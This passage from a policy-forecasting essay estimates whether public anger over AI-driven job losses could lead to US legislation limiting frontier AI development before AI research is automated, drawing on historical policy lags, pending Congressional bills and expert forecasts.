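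Leicht told ChinaTalk that the midterms might be fairly quiet on AI. He thought politicians were waiting to see which way opinion was moving, and that after studying the results they would decide they couldn't face another election without having acted. He expected the time for major legislation to begin in 2027.

Politicians have started to behave as if he is right. Days before the midterms, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a theme for the next presidential campaign. The leading candidates have already taken distinct positions, according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer also calls AI the number-one issue of 2028 (Lehane, *2028*, November 2026), though his job is to shape AI politics, so he has reasons to say so. Campaigns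 can make an issue more important to voters as well as respond to it, so AI could become a priority by 2028 even if unemployment stays low.

### Data centre moratoria

Campaigns against data centres are the clearest case of people demanding restrictions on AI without mass job loss. By September 2026 the protests were affecting American elections, according to Politics and Rights Review's *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (2026), and some campaigners wanted moratoria on new construction. Some kinds of restriction therefore don't require Hall's trigger.

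It is less clear whether these campaigns are really about AI. Saunders discusses the commentator Matthew Yglesias's argument that they are the ordinary local opposition any big project attracts, and takes it seriously without being fully convinced. Leicht partly agrees, recalling that people also objected to Amazon's warehouses, but he thinks residents are also expressing a wider unease about technology and about how much money is arriving and how fast. The explanations are compatible, since people who dislike the noise and people who fear for their jobs can sign the same petition.

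Opponents of a data centre also have advantages that unemployed graduates lack: a specific site to contest, a planning meeting where they can object and often a local official who can refuse permission. Local campaigns can therefore win restrictions quickly without waiting for Congress, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly anger about jobs would produce a national law.

The moratoria also do little to limit frontier AI. Leicht points out that they pause data centre construction but not AI development. Companies could keep training models in the data centres they have, or build in a friendly country such as Australia. A long national moratorium would eventually restrict the supply of computing power, but local ones mostly change where it is located.

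Public protest against AI development itself has been much smaller. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march on AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. An organiser quoted in the article expects concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw larger crowds than fear of extinction does. That supports the hope that job losses could widen the movement, but people who protest over jobs may want quite different laws from those who protest over extinction.

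### How long earlier shocks took

Four earlier shocks give a rough idea of how long governments take to respond. Relief and repression usually come sooner than restrictions on an industry, so the table separates the first major response from the main restriction.

| Shock | First major response | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| English workers begin breaking knitting machines, March 1811 | Parliament makes machine-breaking punishable by death, March 1812 (1 year) | Factory Act limits children's working hours and creates inspectors, August 1833 (22 years) |
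| China joins the World Trade Organization, December 2001 | Congress expands aid for workers displaced by trade, August 2002 (8 months) | Broad American tariffs on Chinese goods begin, July 2018 (over 16 years) |
| The investment bank Lehman Brothers fails, September 15, 2008 | Congress funds a rescue of the banks, October 3, 2008 (18 days) | Dodd-Frank Act regulates the financial industry, July 21, 2010 (22 months) |
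| The United States declares a national emergency over COVID-19, March 13, 2020 | The CARES Act provides about $2 trillion in relief, March 27, 2020 (14 days) | California issues the first statewide stay-at-home order, March 19, 2020 (6 days) |

The English case offers the least hope that angry workers will stop a technology. The Luddites broke machines because they feared for their wages and trade, and Parliament responded by protecting the machines. The 1833 act regulated work in textile mills but didn't ban the equipment. Leicht traces the Labour Party, founded in 1900, back through the trade unions to the Luddites. But very few of these workers could vote in 1811, so a modern democracy should respond faster.

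The China shock is a closer comparison. American factories lost more than 5 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, partly because of Chinese imports. The losses were concentrated in particular towns, while shoppers everywhere got cheaper goods. Even the quick response in the table was part of a bargain over new trade agreements, not a reaction to the effects of China's entry. President Obama put a tariff on Chinese tyres in 2009, but broad tariffs came only under President Trump.

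Trump imposed those tariffs under a 1974 law, so every president since then had the legal power to act. Most of the delay was political. Economists took years to agree on how much damage imports had done, and it took longer for a presidential candidate to win on the issue. The response to gradual displacement by AI could be delayed in the same way, since economists already disagree about how much of the hiring gap AI caused.

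Congress approved money for the banks less than three weeks after Lehman failed, even though the House of Representatives rejected the first version of the bill. It took 22 months to pass a law regulating the banks, although Democrats held the presidency and both chambers for most of that time. Some of the rules took far longer to take effect. Banks had until July 2015, almost seven years after Lehman failed, to comply with the Volcker rule, which restricts them from trading on their own account.

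The pandemic is the best evidence that fear of harm can be enough to get a law passed. The Senate expected heavy job losses when it passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to 0 on March 25, 2020. The next morning, the government reported 3.3 million new claims for unemployment benefits, by far the highest weekly figure up to then. But the senators were voting to give people money, not to restrict what they could do. States could order people to stay at home within days only because governors already had emergency powers and most people expected the orders to be short.

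### Why sudden shocks get faster responses

A sudden shock makes many people unemployed at the same time. Suppose that AI displaces 1.2 million Americans, and that each of them takes six months to find other work. If it happens in a single month, 1.2 million people are out of work together, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to unemployment. If it happens evenly over five years, 20,000 people lose their jobs each month. The number out of work at any time is then

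20,000 × 6 = 120,000,

which adds only 0.07 points. The same number of people suffer, but at any moment the slower loss is a tenth as visible.

The speed of job losses also affects what people blame. A crash follows an obvious event, so people can agree on a cause before they agree on a remedy. During a slow decline, other things change too, and each is another possible explanation. Some workers move or retrain before they have anyone to protest with, and those who enter the job market later may see its poor state as normal.

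Legislators also need a reason to act this month instead of next year. In 2008, markets were falling by the day, and delay did immediate harm that everyone could see. A slow loss of junior jobs has no clear point at which it becomes an emergency.

The political reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 resembled a sudden shock, although the cause was a dangerous capability and not lost jobs. Before April, Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and had mainly tried to override state safety laws (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Their position changed greatly within months of Anthropic's announcement. Leicht told ChinaTalk that worried banks had contacted the Treasury, which helps explain why the treasury secretary became closely involved.

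Leicht thinks the administration overreacted because it had built no capacity to deal with the problem beforehand. He also thinks the resulting policy concentrates too much on cyberattacks, because they caused the alarm. Giving defenders early access to a model lets them repair their software, but it would do little against a model that could design new diseases. A sudden shock leads to a fast policy response to whatever people have just become afraid of, so a jobs shock would probably lead to policies about jobs.

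A law that protects jobs might not restrict frontier development. Schneider suggested that 10% unemployment could make a pause politically possible. Leicht agreed that it would lead to a pause on deployment, but doubted that the pause would extend to development, because people would be upset that AI was suddenly everywhere. Companies could then use their best systems internally to build better ones. Leicht also doubted that any government would accept a full pause that crashed the stock market.

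### The bills in Congress

Congress worked quickly on AI in 2026 by its own standards. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would also have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 they introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls those seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject.

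The June draft addressed jobs only by requiring disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Disclosure might help voters judge how much AI is to blame for job losses, but it would not slow layoffs or AI development.

Progress was harder after the bills had been written. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None had a date for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders to hold a vote.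 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) attributes this cooperation to alarm about AI, at a time when national unemployment was low.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that there were three serious frontier AI bills by December 4. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

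| Bill | Main features | Likely effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent organisations check models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Mostly on release, so internal work could continue |
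| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside the companies, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow | Potentially large |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the binding rule *R*. Its regulator could also limit the inputs to development, such as computing power, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft came soon after the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published an outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), on November 19.

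Hall argues that governments in a crisis turn to whatever proposals are most readily available. In May, those were data centre moratoria, bans on AI in particular sectors and taxes on computing. Frontier bills are now available too, so a Congress under pressure over jobs could pass one because it was ready, even if it had been written to prevent catastrophes. This may be the most plausible way for anger over jobs to slow frontier development, though it depends on safety advocates having already done most of the work.

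### When a rule could take effect

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost at once. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, the dates would be:

| The president signs the bill | Emergency powers begin | Most other measures begin |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Mid-2027 | December 2028 |
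| December 2027 | End of 2027 | June 2029 |
| July 2029, under a new president | Mid-2029 | January 2031 |

The next presidential election is on November 7, 2028. For most of the measures to be in force by then, the president would have to sign the bill by early May 2027, about four months after the new Congress meets.

That seems unlikely. The draft has one Republican backer, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. He could change his mind, as his administration did over Mythos. Otherwise, a law that really limits development may have to wait until a new president takes office in January 2029. Campaign donations from the AI industry could delay it further.

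Even popular AI laws take a while. As of December 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Almost nobody in Congress opposed it, but it took 11 months from its first introduction to the president's signature in May 2025, and websites then had another year to set up a way to remove the images. A frontier AI law could take longer because it would have much richer opponents.

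The White House can act faster than Congress. Its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice of approving models into law. A president can adopt or drop executive measures like these without a vote in Congress. The current measures came from fear of what the models could do, so they are not evidence that job losses would prompt the same response.

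These precedents support a rough estimate of the policy lag after job losses become visible. The figures are in months.

| | Demand | Passage | Start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden losses, answered with emergency powers | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sudden losses, answered with an ordinary law | 3 | 12 | 18 | 33 |
| Gradual losses, answered with an ordinary law | 24 | 18 | 18 | 60 |

The three-month case assumes that Congress acts almost as fast as it did in 2008 and 2020, and that officials then use the new powers against frontier developers. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers are for dangerous models, so officials would presumably need a safety reason to use them. The 33-month case allows a year for passage because the bills already exist. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took about that long, and Dodd-Frank took longer. The 60-month case assumes that voters make AI job losses a priority within one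 election cycle, which is much faster than the political response to the China shock.

The most reasonable central estimate is about three years if the job losses are sudden, and five years or more if they are gradual. Both estimates assume that legislators choose to restrict development at all.

Congress could shorten the lag by passing a law before the job losses come. Hall suggests commitments that take effect automatically when unemployment reaches a set level, mainly to make AI companies share their profits and compensate displaced workers. A similar trigger could tighten limits on frontier training without another vote. But legislators would have to agree to it while most voters still had no personal reason to demand it, and they would need an accepted way to measure how much of the unemployment AI had caused.

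## Combining the dates into a judgement

Anger over lost jobs can slow frontier AI in time only if the date of visible job loss (*J*) plus the policy lag (*L*) comes before the threshold date (*T*), or *J* + *L* < *T*. Nobody knows any of these values. Because all three depend partly on how fast AI improves, choosing a consistent set of values for each of several speeds of progress makes more sense than estimating each one separately.

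For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

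### A worked example

The example below applies those probabilities to slow, medium and fast scenarios. The dates are illustrative, and the threshold for dangerous capabilities is the automation of AI research.

| | Slow | Middling | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Visible job loss, *J* | 2035 | 2032 | 2028 |
| Policy lag, *L* | 5 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Binding rule, *R* | 2040 | 2036 | 2031 |
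| Threshold, *T* | 2041 | 2032 | 2028 |
| Margin, *T* − *R* | +1 year | −4 years | −3 years |
| Rule in time? | Yes | No | No |

For the fast world, the date of visible job losses is when unemployment has risen by two percentage points in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The threshold dates for the fast and middling worlds come from a report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. For the fast world, it cites predictions by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. For the middling world, it cites a simple METR model in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The slow world's threshold date, 2041, is halfway between METR's 2032 and 2050, the date a panel of experts gave for a much broader milestone.

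The other job-loss dates are guesses. The substantial scenario adds only 0.8 points to unemployment by 2030, so a two-point rise might take until 2032. The 2035 date for the slow world is probably too early. The median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which pools many people's predictions, is that American employment will be 0.7% higher in 2035 than in 2025 if AI's test scores stagnate. The lags are three years for sudden losses, five for gradual ones and four for something in between.

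The rule arrives in time only in the slow world, so the probability that it arrives in time is 39%. That estimate isn't much use, because even in the slow world the rule arrives only one year early, and one more year of delay in Congress would cut the probability to zero.

A better version allows for error in the dates. Suppose the true margin follows a bell curve around the figure in the table, with a standard deviation of six years in the slow world, four in the middling one and two in the fast one, because distant dates are harder to forecast. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the chance that the rule arrives in time is

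- slow: Φ(1/6) = 0.566
- middling: Φ(−4/4) = 0.159
- fast: Φ(−3/2) = 0.067

Weighting these gives

0.386 × 0.566 + 0.474 × 0.159 + 0.140 × 0.067 ≈ 0.30.

This 30% is the chance that the timing works, assuming that anger over job losses leads to a limit on frontier development. That anger could easily lead to retraining schemes or limits on deployment instead. If it led to a limit on development only half the time, the chance that job losses would slow development in time would be 15%.

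### Which input matters most

Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Chance that the rule is in time |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Superforecasters' weights: 45% slow, 42.4% middling, 12.6% fast | 33% |
| Weights of 15% slow, 50% middling, 35% fast | 19% |
| Every lag two years longer | 20% |
| Every lag two years shorter | 46% |
| Emergency powers used within three months in every world | 61% |
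| Threshold is a model inside a company that can hack like Mythos Preview | 0% |
| Threshold is automated research that anyone can download, half a year later | 34% |
| Threshold is a more advanced AI, five years later | 73% |

The choice of threshold affects the answer most. Shortening the lag by a year has the same effect as reaching the threshold a year later, because only the margin matters. But plausible lags range from three months to a little over five years, while the dates for the thresholds people worry about range from April 2026, when a company already had the hacking model, to the 2040s or later. Two people who agree about jobs and Congress could still give answers of 0% and 73% because they chose different thresholds.

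Estimates for a single threshold can also change quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in the first quarter of 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The same shift in the date for automated research would lower the 30% estimate to about 22%.

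The weights matter less than the threshold, but the economists' weights now look too favourable to the slow world. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already had a METR time horizon of about 12 hours. At least the programming part of the slow scenario was therefore close to true when the survey ended, four years early. (METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, and the scenario also includes household robots.)

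Forecasters have underestimated AI before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This is a good reason to prefer the weights of 15%, 50% and 35%, which give 19%.

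Those weights could still be too low for the fast world. The rapid scenario in the economists' survey requires robots that can work in any home or factory, but a company can automate AI research without robots. AI might therefore pass the threshold by 2028 even in a world that fits the survey's moderate scenario.

The 30% also makes job losses look more useful than they are, because the rule is most likely to arrive in time in the world with the least danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Taking 5% for the middling world, which is an assumption, the share of the danger that lies in cases where the rule is in time is

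(0.386 × 2 × 0.566 + 0.474 × 5 × 0.159 + 0.140 × 10 × 0.067) / (0.386 × 2 + 0.474 × 5 + 0.140 × 10) ≈ 0.20.

With the economists' weights, visible job losses arrive early enough in 30% of cases, but those cases account for only 20% of the danger. A rule would presumably prevent only some of that 20%.

### Why the dates are not independent

A tempting shortcut is to forecast the rule and the threshold separately and then combine the two forecasts as if they had nothing to do with each other. Using the single dates from the first table, without the bell curves, there are nine combinations:

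| | Threshold in 2041 (38.6%) | Threshold in 2032 (47.4%) | Threshold in 2028 (14.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in 2040 (38.6%) | In time | Late | Late |
| Rule in 2036 (47.4%) | In time | Late | Late |
| Rule in 2031 (14.0%) | In time | In time | Late |

If the dates were independent, every rule would beat a 2041 threshold and the 2031 rule would also beat a 2032 threshold, so the probability would be

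0.386 + 0.140 × 0.474 ≈ 0.45,

instead of 39%. The error is larger with the weights that allow for recent progress, where treating the dates as independent raises the probability from 15% to about 33%.

The extra successes come from pairs of dates that require AI to improve fast enough to cause early job losses but slowly enough to delay dangerous capabilities. With the economists' weights, these pairs account for two-thirds of the 45%. Most are implausible because the same models that displace office workers also help automate AI research.

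Between the slow world and the fast one, the threshold moves 13 years earlier but visible job loss only seven, because employers still have to reorganise and workers still have to lose their jobs before their neighbours notice. Sudden losses get a faster response, but this shortens the lag by only two years. The next presidential election is in November 2028 however good the models are, and the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures begin would also be the same in every world.

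In the example, the moderate-progress scenario has the worst margin, because AI improves fast enough to reach the threshold in 2032 but job losses are too gradual to cause an emergency. This result is tentative, since different dates could reverse it, but it is a reason not to assume that moderate progress leaves enough time for a political response.

Published forecasts also suggest that employment responds only weakly to faster AI. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected unemployment of about 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so 6% would be Hall's two-point rise, but two years later than in the example's fast world. Moving job loss in that world from 2028 to 2030 would reduce the chance of a timely rule from 7% to under 1%. On Metaculus, the median forecast is that employment in 2030 will be 0.9% lower than in 2025, or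 0.9% higher if AI's test scores stagnate.

But AI progress and job loss are only loosely linked. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. Employers might very quickly adopt models little better than today's, which would make some of the mismatched pairs realistic. The right probability likely lies between the matched and the independent answers, and nearer the matched one.

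Direct forecasts leave the job-loss date uncertain. *AI Employment Futures*, an online tracker, listed a median Metaculus forecast of 6.19% unemployment for 2027 and a 44% chance on the prediction market Manifold that AI would cause a visible economic break by 2028. Those numbers would put *J* in 2027 or 2028. But they date from the spring of 2026, before unemployment fell to 4.0%, and an ordinary recession could also raise unemployment to 6.19%. By December, the median forecast on Metaculus was that employment in 2027 would be the same as in 2025.

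A low unemployment forecast can also include some chance that a slowdown in AI succeeds. One Metaculus forecaster, for example, mentions that pushback against AI might cause a pause, which would keep unemployment normal. The test needs the dates at which job losses would become visible and the threshold would be reached if nobody slowed AI down.

### If fear comes before unemployment

Backlash might start while unemployment is still low. The rule's date would then depend mainly on the political calendar. Suppose that fear for jobs makes AI a leading issue in the 2028 election, a new president signs a law in July 2029, and its main limits on development begin in January 2031. That date is the same in all three worlds. It is about ten years before the slow world's threshold, one year before the middling world's and three years after the fast world's. With the same bell curves, the chance that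 the rule is in time is

0.386 × 0.952 + 0.474 × 0.599 + 0.140 × 0.067 ≈ 0.66.

This is more than twice the original 30%, almost entirely because the rule no longer requires job losses to happen first. But voters who are only afraid may push less hard for a limit on development than voters who have lost work. If fear were half as likely as real job losses to lead to a limit, the two routes would be about equally promising.

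In the fast world, even a law prompted by fear comes too late unless the current president signs it. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by June 2027, its emergency powers would be available before the threshold in all three worlds, but officials would still have to use them against AI development.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts who expected a late date argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

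These forecasts are about release and safety rather than development or jobs. The odds of a stronger rule are lower. In March 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23%, though very few people had traded on the question.

A government can also issue a narrow executive order within days. The American directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 came three days after the model's release in June 2026. But the directive didn't stop Anthropic from developing new models, and according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable by June 30.

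Speed also carries risks. IFP worries that a backlash against AI's disruptions could produce badly reasoned measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would also take computing power away from safety work and ordinary users, who would have a reason to oppose it.

### Common mistakes

People who assume the public has already noticed a payroll gap put *J* too early. This mistake is easy to spot because their date for visible job loss is in the past. If job losses had become visible in 2026 and a rule followed in three years, the example's answer would rise from 30% to 79%. A hiring gap can last a long time without becoming a crisis. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with up to a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near that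 level through 2040.

The opposite error is to see 4.0% unemployment while hiring falls and conclude that nothing has happened. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected 61.5% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030 if AI progress was slow, and 59.3% if it was rapid. With about 270 million adults, the difference is roughly 6 million people, none of whom would count as unemployed. Metaculus forecasters expect 9.5% unemployment among new graduates in 2030, even though they expect total employment to fall by less than 1%. The graduates' parents may well notice before the national unemployment rate rises. If that brought visible job loss forward by two years, the 30% would become 46%.

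Another mistake is to move the threshold after AI has crossed it. Someone who feared a model that could hack like Mythos Preview should have recorded a failure in April 2026, because no rule was in force. Automated research is a reasonable next worry, but it is a different harm and needs its own forecast. A person who quietly replaces each threshold with a later one could see the estimate rise from 0% to 30% and then to 73% while the world became more dangerous. The remedy is to write down in advance the capability, the harm and the test for whether AI has crossed the threshold.

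Counting a bill as a rule in force puts *R* too early. If the SAFE AI Act counted from its publication as a draft in 2026, the rule would be in time in all three worlds, even though a draft restricts nobody. It is the same mistake to count a law that only requires companies to publish safety plans, or an order that the government withdraws a few weeks later. A useful check is to ask what a developer must stop doing, and from what date.

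### Indicators to watch

Labour statistics may reveal the fast world too late. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, while the example's fast world reaches its threshold in 2028. Until then, evidence about AI research and Congress should probably affect the judgement more than a monthly jobs report. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its payroll figures every month, so they can give an early signal if the hiring gap begins to widen faster.

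The trigger readings below are rough judgements. The last column shows how each one affects the chance that job losses prompt a rule before AI research is automated.

| Indicator | Recent reading | Reading that should move the judgement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| National unemployment | 4.0% in November 2026 | 5% or more, without a recession to explain it | Raises it |
| Young workers' hiring gap | Widening by just over a third of a point a month | More than a full point a month for six months | Raises it slightly |
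| Job cuts that employers blame on AI | About 21,000 in November 2026 | 100,000 a month for three months | Raises it |
| Share of American work that involves AI | About 1.4% in mid-2026 | Still about 2% at the start of 2028 | Lowers it, unless AI research also slows |
| People who name AI as the country's top issue | At most 1% in April 2026 | 10% or more | Raises it, by shortening the lag |
| Federal limits on frontier development | Bills and drafts only | A signed law with a start date before 2029 | Raises it a lot |
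| Pace of AI progress at Anthropic, compared with before October 2025 | About 1.9 times | Above 2.25 times, or back to about 1 | Lowers it if above 2.25; raises it if back to 1 |
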